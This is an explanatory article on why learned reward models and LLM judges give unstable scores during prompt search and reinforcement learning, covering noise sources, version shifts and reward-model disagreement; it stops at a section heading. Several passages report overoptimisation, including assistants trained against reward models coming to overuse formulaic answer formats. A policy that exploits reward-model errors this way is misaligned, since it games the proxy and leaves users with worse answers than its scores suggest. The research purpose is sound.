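# Instability of learned reward models during prompt and policy optimisation

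## Learned rewards and the optimisers that use them

A learned reward is a score that one model assigns to the output of another. Developers use such scores to improve language models after their initial training. They collect outputs, score them, and change the system so that later outputs score higher. For some tasks, an ordinary program can score outputs by checking a final number against an answer key or running code against tests, but most tasks have no such program. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The step from one state to the next is known exactly, but nothing outside the model supplies the reward, so developers have to build it from data about what people value.

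An optimiser can get its scores from two kinds of evaluator, reward models and judges. A reward model is a network trained on preference or quality labels to give an output a numerical score. A judge is a general language model prompted to score outputs or to choose between them. Both produce a proxy score, a number that stands in for true quality and that the optimiser tries to raise.

A proxy score can change even when quality doesn't. This can happen when the same judge scores the same answer again, when developers retrain the reward model, or when the system being optimised starts writing new kinds of answers. These errors would be tolerable if they affected all outputs equally, but optimisation selects for high scores and so tends to favour outputs whose scores are too high.

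### How comparisons become a score

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the usual training data for a reward model are comparisons. Each record holds a prompt $x$, the response a rater preferred and the response the rater rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, ties these choices to hidden scores $r$:

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

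Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead raises the chance of winning to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%.

To build the scorer, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small "head" that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the representation stayed fixed, this would be logistic regression on differences between feature vectors. In practice, training changes the whole network. Because the formula uses only differences between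 scores, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the fit, which matters when developers average several reward models.

A reward model can match people's preferences roughly as well as people match one another and still mispredict more than a quarter of comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes labellers ranking between four and nine responses to each prompt, with every pair in a ranking used as a comparison. Any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. When the researchers split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, the models predicted those groups' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the left-out group's choices with 69.6%. Some of the mispredictions come from noise in the labels, and the rest are errors that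 an optimiser may find.

### How a judge produces a score

An LLM judge needs only instructions, not preference data of its own. The prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) required an explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, so that a program could extract the number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a very similar template, along with one for choosing the better of two responses and a method that supplies a reference answer for comparison.

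A language model's judgement can also be scored from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, instead of from its written verdict. After a yes-or-no question, the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this score as its baseline. The score varies continuously, whereas a sampled verdict is a single bit and loses most of the information about how outputs rank.

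The scoring format affects how finely a judge distinguishes between responses. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score the same 15,406 responses under five formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values, mostly multiples of five, which gave the scale about the same resolution as 7 to 12 equally used levels. With accept-or-reject verdicts, the top score was tied in 77 to 78% of prompts, so a program told to keep the best response usually had to choose at random. These figures are for judges that always output their most probable verdict. Using the verdict probabilities instead would break many of the ties.

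Asking a judge to compare responses directly also reduces ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had the same judge score the responses in 7,000 pairs separately and also compare them directly. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, and direct comparison tied on 3.9%. Direct comparison also raised the judge's share of the possible gain over random choice from 21.1% to 61.2%, though the set included 500 easy control pairs that push such figures up. However, direct comparison is sensitive to the order of the responses. In the experiments of Gondara and colleagues, two judges tended to favour whichever response came second, and the third had a stronger bias towards the first.

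### Selecting and training on the score

Best-of-n, the simplest optimiser, leaves the language model unchanged. It draws $n$ outputs for an input and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This selection still changes the policy, which is the distribution over outputs a user sees for each input. KL divergence measures this change in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. For best-of-n, it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With 16 samples, this bound is about 1.8 nats.

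Best-of-n depends only on how a judge ranks the outputs for one input, which common checks of a judge don't measure. Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate responses each. Across all responses, its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, a level many teams would accept. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and choosing the response with the highest score achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. This happened because 74% of the variance in the judge's scores lay between prompts. The scores helped identify which prompts had drawn good responses overall, but that information doesn't help in choosing among four responses to the same prompt.

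Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's weights. The standard objective rewards a high average score and charges for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This problem has an exact solution, in which each output's new probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reward model overrates an output by $\delta$, the odds of that output against a correctly scored one grow by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.25$, an error of half a point multiplies them by more than seven. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move in response to any score, but it does not distinguish correct scores from wrong ones. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023),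 in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore treat it as a complement to better reward models, not a substitute for them.

In practice, training approaches this solution in small steps. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples outputs, scores them, and computes an advantage for each, which is roughly how much better the output scored than expected. It then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, clipping the ratio between new and old probabilities so that no single update moves the policy far. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected score and is typically about as large as the policy.

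*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares outputs with one another. For each question it samples a group of $G$ outputs (64 in the original work), scores them, and sets

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of output $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Four outputs with scores 8, 6, 6 and 4 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that if all four score the same, the policy has nothing to learn from, however bad the outputs were. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that scores of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 yield exactly the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4. A group whose scores differ only through noise in the evaluator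 can therefore change the policy as much as a group with real differences in quality.

### Searching over prompts

Prompt optimisation keeps the weights fixed and edits the instructions or worked examples that the model receives. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, describe a large family of these systems as one loop. Each round produces a changed version, usually written by another language model, tests it on a limited number of tasks, and keeps it only if it scores higher than the current version. These tasks form the selection set, which most systems reuse across rounds.

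Two current prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, arrange the loop differently. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as an alternative to reinforcement learning. The optimiser keeps a growing pool of candidate prompts. Each round, it picks one as a parent and runs it on a small batch of examples. A language model reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, then rewrites part of the prompt. The revised prompt runs on the same batch, and it gets a full evaluation on the validation set only if its average score on that batch is strictly higher than its parent's (*AdaGEPA*, 2026). In the software framework DSPy, the default batch holds three examples, so with right-or-wrong grading, one more correct answer than the parent can be enough for a candidate to reach full evaluation.

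To choose a parent, GEPA finds the candidates with the top score on each validation item, discards any that another candidate dominates, and samples among the rest in proportion to the number of items on which each has the top score. This keeps prompts that do well on unusual items, even if their average score is not the highest. At the end of the run, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set. Agrawal and colleagues report that across six tasks it beat GRPO by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer runs of the system, which explains the interest in such methods.

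*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the optimiser from which MIPROv2 descends. MIPROv2 writes its candidate instructions and sets of examples before searching over combinations of them. It uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which combination to try next. According to DSPy's *MIPROv2* documentation, each trial by default scores a combination on 35 validation items, and at regular intervals the optimiser runs the combination with the best average score on the full validation set. It returns the combination that did best on the full set.

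GEPA compares parent and child prompts on the same items, so an easy batch helps both. MIPROv2 draws its small batches at random, so a combination can lead because its items happened to be easy, until the full evaluation compares the leading combinations on the same items. Both optimisers accept any scoring function. Scores based on an answer key still vary with the choice of items and the model's own answers, and using a judge instead adds the judge's errors.

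### What a single score contains

Suppose evaluator $m$ scores output $y$ for input $x$ on its $k$-th call. Once scores and quality are on the same scale, the score splits into four terms:

$$s_{m,k}(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_m(x) + e_m(x,y) + \varepsilon_{m,k}(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is true quality. The offset $b_m(x)$ is the evaluator's average error over the starting policy's answers to $x$. For example, a judge may score every answer to an easy question too high. The evaluator's error $e_m(x,y)$ is the remaining error on this particular output, averaged over infinitely many repeated calls. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the random error of a single call and has mean zero.

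In an invented example, an answer to a cooking question has a true quality of 6 out of 10. Evaluators A and B each score it twice. Both score answers to this question half a point too high, and A also overrates this answer because of its confident tone.

| | Score | True quality | Offset for the input | Evaluator's error | Error of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first call | 8.2 | 6.0 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
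| A, second call | 7.8 | 6.0 | +0.5 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| B, first call | 6.0 | 6.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| B, second call | 6.4 | 6.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

An optimiser has access only to the first column, which doesn't show that B's first score is exactly right by luck. Repeated calls reveal the last term, and a second evaluator reveals differences in evaluator error. Neither reveals the half point that A and B share, which can be found only by checking the answer another way. The same would be true of a bias towards a confident tone if both had it.

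For a choice between two answers to the same input, the offset drops out:

$$s_m(x,y_2) - s_m(x,y_1) = \Delta q + \Delta e_m + \Delta\varepsilon$$

The offset is therefore harmless in best-of-n and GRPO, which compare outputs for the same input, and in a prompt search that scores candidate prompts on the same items. The other two error terms remain in all of these comparisons.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and repetition alone accounted for 44.7% of the variance in the scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared variation between runs with variation between judges on the same scale. The standard deviation of a single judge's scores over ten runs was about 0.05, while the standard deviation across three judges was between 0.10 and 0.22, depending on the quality being assessed. Part of the variation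 between judges is a constant difference in strictness. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that such constant differences were the dominant source of variance in benchmark results. They do not harm an optimiser that uses one judge throughout.

A study's design determines which terms it can separate. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same texts and split the variance into text, model and remainder components. The remainder combines random noise ($\varepsilon$) with consistent differences in how particular models score particular texts ($e_m$), and only repeated calls to the same model on the same text can separate the two. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that collecting more test items does not change the error from differences between judges.

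### Four meanings of instability

Writers on learned rewards use "unstable" for at least four things, and remedies for one often do nothing for another.

The $\varepsilon$ term is repeat-call noise. For example, the same evaluator might score the same answer 8.2 and then 7.8. Averaging several calls reduces this noise. It does harm mainly when an optimiser selects the candidate with the highest measured score, because noise has probably raised that score above the candidate's true quality. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse.

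Disagreement between trained models concerns $e_m$. Averaged over many calls, A would give the cooking answer 7.9 and B would give it 6.3, and more calls would not close that gap. Such a gap can arise even when the training data are the same. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds and had nearly equal accuracy on validation data, yet the models often gave their highest scores to different samples from the same set.

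Under distribution shift, the outputs change while the evaluator stays the same. For example, the policy might begin to open every answer with a bulleted summary, a style rare in A's training data. If A overrates that style by three points, its accuracy falls even though its parameters have not changed. Users can cause the same problem without any optimiser by asking new kinds of question.

The search itself causes overoptimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Any of the error terms can contribute, but the evaluator's error is the most dangerous in training because it is consistent and pushes the policy the same way at each update, whereas random errors in single calls tend to cancel over thousands of updates.

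A reward model can give repeatable scores and still prefer the worse answer. A scalar reward model involves no sampling and returns practically the same number on every call, so its $\varepsilon$ is close to zero. Suppose A is such a model, and a second answer to the cooking question has a true quality of 4.5 and a bulleted summary that earns it an error of +3.2. A gives the second answer 8.2 and the first 7.9, so it chooses the second, worse answer every time. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, assistants trained for helpfulness against reward models of this kind came to overuse formulaic answer formats.

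## Why the same output gets different scores

Repeat-call noise is the variation in an evaluator's results when it judges the same input repeatedly with the same model, prompt and settings. Researchers measure it as the standard deviation of the scores or, for a judge that picks a winner, as the share of verdicts that change. Scores can also differ because a developer has reworded the judge prompt or a provider has replaced the model behind a name. Either change produces a new evaluator with its own consistent errors, which averaging over more calls will not remove. Someone who sees only two different scores for one answer can't tell which of these causes produced the difference.

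### Sampling temperature

An LLM judge writes its verdict one token at a time, and the temperature setting controls how random each choice is. At temperature 1 the judge samples from the model's probabilities, while at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. If the judge writes an explanation before scoring, a different word early in the explanation can lead to a different score.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges by having each compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on about a third of the pairs, but on 28% of pairs more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the most common one. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures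 probably overstate the effect of chance, because the order of the two answers varied at random between trials and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever came first. The answers in each pair were also deliberately close in quality.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how temperature affects essay marking, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A smaller set of runs at temperature 0 showed that sampling accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge, and one judge became fully repeatable. Average scores differed by at most 9 points between the two temperatures, so lowering the temperature made the judges more consistent without making them noticeably stricter or more lenient.

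### Why noise remains at temperature 0

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs an enormous number of these rounded additions to compute the probability of each token.

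The same request can produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the software can split up the additions differently for different batch sizes, which can change the rounding. Rounding alone doesn't make the results random. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a test program repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and gets identical results down to the last bit. Willison (2025) quotes the post's conclusion that varying server load is the primary reason nearly all hosted models give varying outputs, whatever type of processor they run on.

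At temperature 0, such small differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. A rounding difference can then change which token is chosen, and the rest of the judge's text follows from that choice. Reading the verdict directly from the probabilities avoids most of this problem. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test in which five hosted decision models, which return a choice and its probability, were each sent the same 50 comparisons twice. Jev 1.14 returned exactly the same numbers only 36% of the time, and its probabilities moved by 0.014 on average, but none of its decisions changed. Four of the five models repeated every decision, and the fifth repeated 96%.

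Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size removes this source of noise but runs more slowly. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, cites a test in which a job took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with deterministic software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two separate reinforcement learning runs using such software produced identical training curves. Developers can install it for a judge they run themselves, but users of a hosted judge depend on the provider.

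The noise that remains on hosted services varies greatly between judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on one cloud platform, keeping the model versions and the answers under comparison fixed. The chance that two runs disagreed on a verdict ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Arena-Hard benchmark, it was 4.9%. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons, and on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects batch effects but did not isolate the cause. If the platform sometimes returned stored responses, the true disagreement rates are higher.

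How much scores vary between runs also depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that between 89% and 94% of marks on structured questions were identical across five runs at temperature 0. When DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 essays six times, also at temperature 0, no essay received the same marks in every run, and the standard deviation of an essay's total was about 3 marks. Two companies each served the model for three of the runs, and the instability was not specific to either.

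### Changes to the judge's prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, distinguish trivial edits to a prompt from real changes of instruction. They use typos, extra line breaks and synonyms to test whether one prompt gives stable scores. They treat a reordered or reframed set of criteria as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

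Rewording a prompt can change verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged ten questions with two equivalent prompts, the most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 model-question pairs. With only 20 calls per prompt, though, the most common verdict on some close questions would have changed by chance.

Yorke (2026) separated the two effects in *Behind Aggregate Scores* by also rerunning every prompt unchanged. Yorke used a single version of GPT-4.1, at temperature 0, to compare fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard questions. The model judged each pair in both orders, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win, a tie or a loss.

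Three runs with the default prompt gave GPT-4.1 mini overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But an average of 21.2% of the questions changed outcome between two such runs. The overall score barely changed because these changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 questions moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of questions switched from one winner to the other. Close questions changed most often. Those that had been tied in a separate run changed 43% of the time, while those with the clearest winners changed about 5% of the time.

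Rewording the prompt added to this instability. A version that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes relative to the default, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns alone would explain, while the overall score moved by only half a point. A version that asked for the verdict without reasoning, and dropped several other instructions, changed 41.6% of outcomes and lowered the overall score by 4.1 points. It was much more repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and an optimiser can't use a tie to choose between candidates.

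Repeat-call noise is separate from the effect of answer order. Ayyagari reversed the order of the answers in one set of 80 comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts at almost the same rate in both orders (2.86% and 2.89%). Judging in both orders therefore helps against a preference for one position, but it doesn't remove chance variation.

### Changes of model version

Many model names are aliases that a provider can point at a newer version, so a judge can change without any edit to the code that calls it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges and found a difference in strictness within every pair. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered average essay scores by 133 points out of 1,000, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The other three shifts were +45, −19 and −71, so newer judges were not reliably stricter or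 more lenient. All the judges ran on a hosted platform, and changes in its serving software may have contributed to these shifts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of judge models, using downloadable models with fixed weights to rule out unannounced changes. The judges scored a fixed pool of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a specific explanation for each one, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% differed from those in version 3.1's. Some of that turnover could be sampling noise, since the judges ran at temperature 0.6, but a judge that gives nearly every proposal the same score can hardly rank them. On code reviews, Mistral Small 3.2 still told good work from bad.

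A uniform shift in strictness matters to an optimiser when the judge's version changes during a run, because the optimiser then compares new scores with stored scores from a stricter or more lenient version. Rescaling the stored scores corrects this. If the new version ranks outputs differently, rescaling doesn't help and the old candidates have to be scored again. A version like Mistral Small 3.2 is unusable for that task and prompt.

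Developers can detect such changes by regularly rescoring a fixed set of outputs. In Sunkavalli's simulations, rescoring 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Staying on one version avoids the problem only while the provider keeps it available, and one provider withdrew a judge during the study.

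### What averaging cannot correct

Averaging $k$ calls to the same evaluator leaves its consistent errors in place. In the terms introduced earlier, the expected squared error of the average is

$$\big(b_m(x) + e_m(x,y)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{call}}^2}{k}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{call}}$ is the standard deviation of repeated scores. More calls reduce only the second term. In the earlier example, evaluator A gave the cooking answer 7.9 on average, and its true quality was 6.0. If single calls have a standard deviation of 0.3, nine calls reduce the standard error to 0.1. The result would look precise, with a 95% interval of roughly 7.7 to 8.1, and still be almost two points too high.

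Real judges can be very repeatable and still wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small local judges scored 300 answers three times each on a 100-point scale. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated with the average of nine human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34, and were too high by 23 and 10 points on average. The human raters agreed closely with one another, so noise in their ratings explains little of their disagreement with the judges. Larger judges can fail in the same way. In the physics study, DeepSeek-V3.2's rankings of the essays correlated at about 0.85 from one run to the next but at only about 0.1 with the human ranking.

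Different judges can also agree and still be wrong. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) gave the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers to three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges. The official rules did not settle how to mark an answer that reached the correct conclusion but left out a decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. On average, 22 of the LLM judges scored in or near the higher range, and none consistently scored in the lower one. If the stricter examiner was right, averaging the judges' scores would only make the wrong score look more certain.

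### More items or more calls

When an optimiser scores a prompt, it usually averages over many items, and the average has two sources of random error. Items differ from one another, so another set would give another average, and each score also contains repeat-call noise. For $n$ randomly chosen items with $k$ independent calls on each, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{call}}^2/k}{n}$$

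Here $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ is the standard deviation between items after removing repeat-call noise. Extra calls per item reduce only the second term in the numerator, while extra items reduce the whole expression. For a fixed total number of calls, the variance is smallest when each call uses a different item.

Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, items' average scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and repeated calls on the same item have a standard deviation of 10. Scoring 50 items once each gives a mean score with a standard error of 3.2 points. Scoring each item five times reduces the standard error only to 2.9, and no number of repeated calls can bring it below 2.8. Using the same 250 calls to score 250 different items reduces it to 1.4.

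The benefit of repeating calls depends on how much the outputs differ. Based on the variance estimates in Sunkavalli's essay audit, noise between repeated calls makes up about 9% of the variance in one judge's scores, so five calls per essay would reduce the standard error of an average by only about 4%. Repetition accounted for 44.7% of the variance in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, so five calls would reduce the standard error there by about 20%. One likely reason is that Sunkavalli sampled essays from across the range of human marks, whereas the answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?* were all meant to be good and averaged between 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

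Testing two prompts on the same items, as GEPA does, cancels the items' shared difficulty. The variance of the average difference is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\sigma_{d}^2 + 2\sigma_{\text{call}}^2/k}{n}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation, across items, of the noise-free difference between the prompts. Repeat-call noise counts twice because both scores contain it. If $\sigma_d$ is 5 points in the example above, the standard errors become:

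| Items | Calls per item | Calls per prompt | Standard error of one prompt's average | Standard error of the difference on the same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

If two prompts were scored on separate sets of 50 items, with one judge call per item, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 4.5. Scoring both prompts on the same items cuts this by more than half. It also makes repeated calls more useful, because variation between calls on the same item is then the larger part of the remaining error. Adding new items still reduces the error slightly more for the same number of judge calls, but each new item also requires running the system being optimised, so repeating calls can be more efficient.

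### Rankings and single verdicts

Studies that call judges stable usually look at averages over a whole benchmark. *ListQA* (2026) used an open-weight judge to rescore 9,045 answers from each of three models five times at temperature 0.7. Each model's average stayed within a range of 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the smallest gap between models was 0.027. The ranking did not change, but the scores of 10% to 14% of individual answers varied across the five runs. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) likewise found that averages from three scoring runs varied little compared with the gaps between models.

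Rankings are less stable when candidates have similar scores. In Ayyagari's experiment, the top model, top three and top five out of ten were the same in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. Yorke ran the same evaluation three times, and GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models because several neighbours were within about two points of it. Some of these close rankings would remain uncertain even if the judge gave identical scores every time. On Arena-Hard, the limited number of questions was enough to make six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's ranking statistically inseparable, and adding judge noise did not change that count.

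A single verdict has no other items to cancel its noise. Yorke's 21.2% is well above Ayyagari's highest rate, and Yorke suggests several reasons, including the use of two closely matched models, the combination of two calls into one outcome and perhaps the written reasoning. In both sets of results, the changes are concentrated in a minority of comparisons, so the average rate is a poor guide to any particular verdict.

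Taking the majority vote of repeated calls makes a judge's scores more stable, but it helps least on questions where the judge is least certain. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time. A majority vote of three calls raised this to about 90%, and a vote of 11 raised it to 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 calls to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. These figures measure only how many calls a vote needs to match the judge's usual answer, which may be wrong.

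How much an optimiser needs repeat scores therefore depends on the decision it is making. Best-of-n and the labelling of preference pairs rely on individual verdicts, while a final choice between two prompts can use an average over hundreds of items. A prompt search that screens candidates on three items can average over only those three. With the standard deviations in the example above, the difference between two prompts on the same three items would have a standard error of almost 9 points.

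## Why equally trained reward models disagree

Training a scalar reward model again can reveal some of its errors, because two equally accurate models often score different answers highest. These errors can't be found by calling the same model repeatedly, since repeated calls give no information about its errors.

### Underspecification

Training is underspecified when the data do not determine how a model behaves on new inputs, so that equally accurate models disagree on those inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many exact solutions.

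Suppose a reward model scores an answer as $a \times \text{length} + b \times \text{detail}$, and in every training comparison the more detailed answer is longer by the same amount. The model's fit then depends only on $a + b$. A model that rewards only length ($a=1$, $b=0$) and one that rewards only detail ($a=0$, $b=1$) therefore fit equally well, both on the training data and on held-out comparisons of the same kind. If a policy then writes a padded answer with length 5 and detail 1, the length model scores it 5 and the detail model scores it 1. Both models give 2 to a concise answer with length 2 and detail 2, so only the length model ranks the padded answer above the concise one.

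In a real network, arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights partly determine which of these solutions training reaches. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the training data themselves favour the wrong cue. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions. Any accurate model trained on those images would tend to learn the same shortcut, so comparing several models would not expose it.

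D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, and running them on stress tests, inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. If some models do well and others badly, the training data did not determine the behaviour, whereas if all the models get worse by the same amount, the new inputs may just be harder. The researchers found such differences between models in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

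### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

Eisenstein and colleagues applied this idea to reward models, using a design that separates the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set each model's starting weights and its sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same task data, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article.

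The 25 models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. At the largest size, they correctly predicted on average 71.4% of preferences between Reddit summaries and 69.2% of preferences between dialogue replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points. The standard deviation never exceeded 1.2 points for any task or model size.

Best-of-n selection separated them. The table shows how often two of the largest models chose the same output from the same set of samples.

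| Samples | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different pretraining seeds | Dialogue, same pretraining seed | Dialogue, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 75% | 67% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |
| 32 | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% |

When choosing among 16 samples, reward models from different pretraining runs picked the same output in 39% to 45% of cases across both tasks and all model sizes, compared with about 6% for random choice. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed in 55% to 70% of cases. Pretraining therefore accounts for a good deal of the disagreement, even though all the models learned their preferences from the same comparisons.

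Some of this disagreement is harmless. With more samples, the best ones are likely to be closer in quality, so two models can choose different outputs that are about equally good. Comparing the models' scores gives a better measure of the harm. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, its score for the chosen summary was 2.2 points above its average for a single sample. The gain was 1.7 points when models from other pretraining runs did the scoring. About three quarters of the apparent improvement therefore carried over to the other models, and the rest was specific to the model that made the choice.

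Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the current policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. The policy was moving towards summaries unlike those in the preference data, which therefore provided less evidence about how to score them. Collecting new comparisons of such outputs can supply some of the missing evidence, and averaging models from several pretraining runs removes some of the errors they don't share.

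Sharing a pretraining run mattered at every size tested, but the effect of size differed between tasks. When a reward model chose the best of 32 dialogue replies, models from the same pretraining run scored its choice higher than models from other runs did. This difference fell from 0.23 points at 220 million parameters to 0.13 at 3 billion. For summaries, it rose from 0.18 to 0.26. These models are small by current standards, and the range of sizes is too narrow to show what happens in much larger ones.

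### The free offset in Bradley–Terry scores

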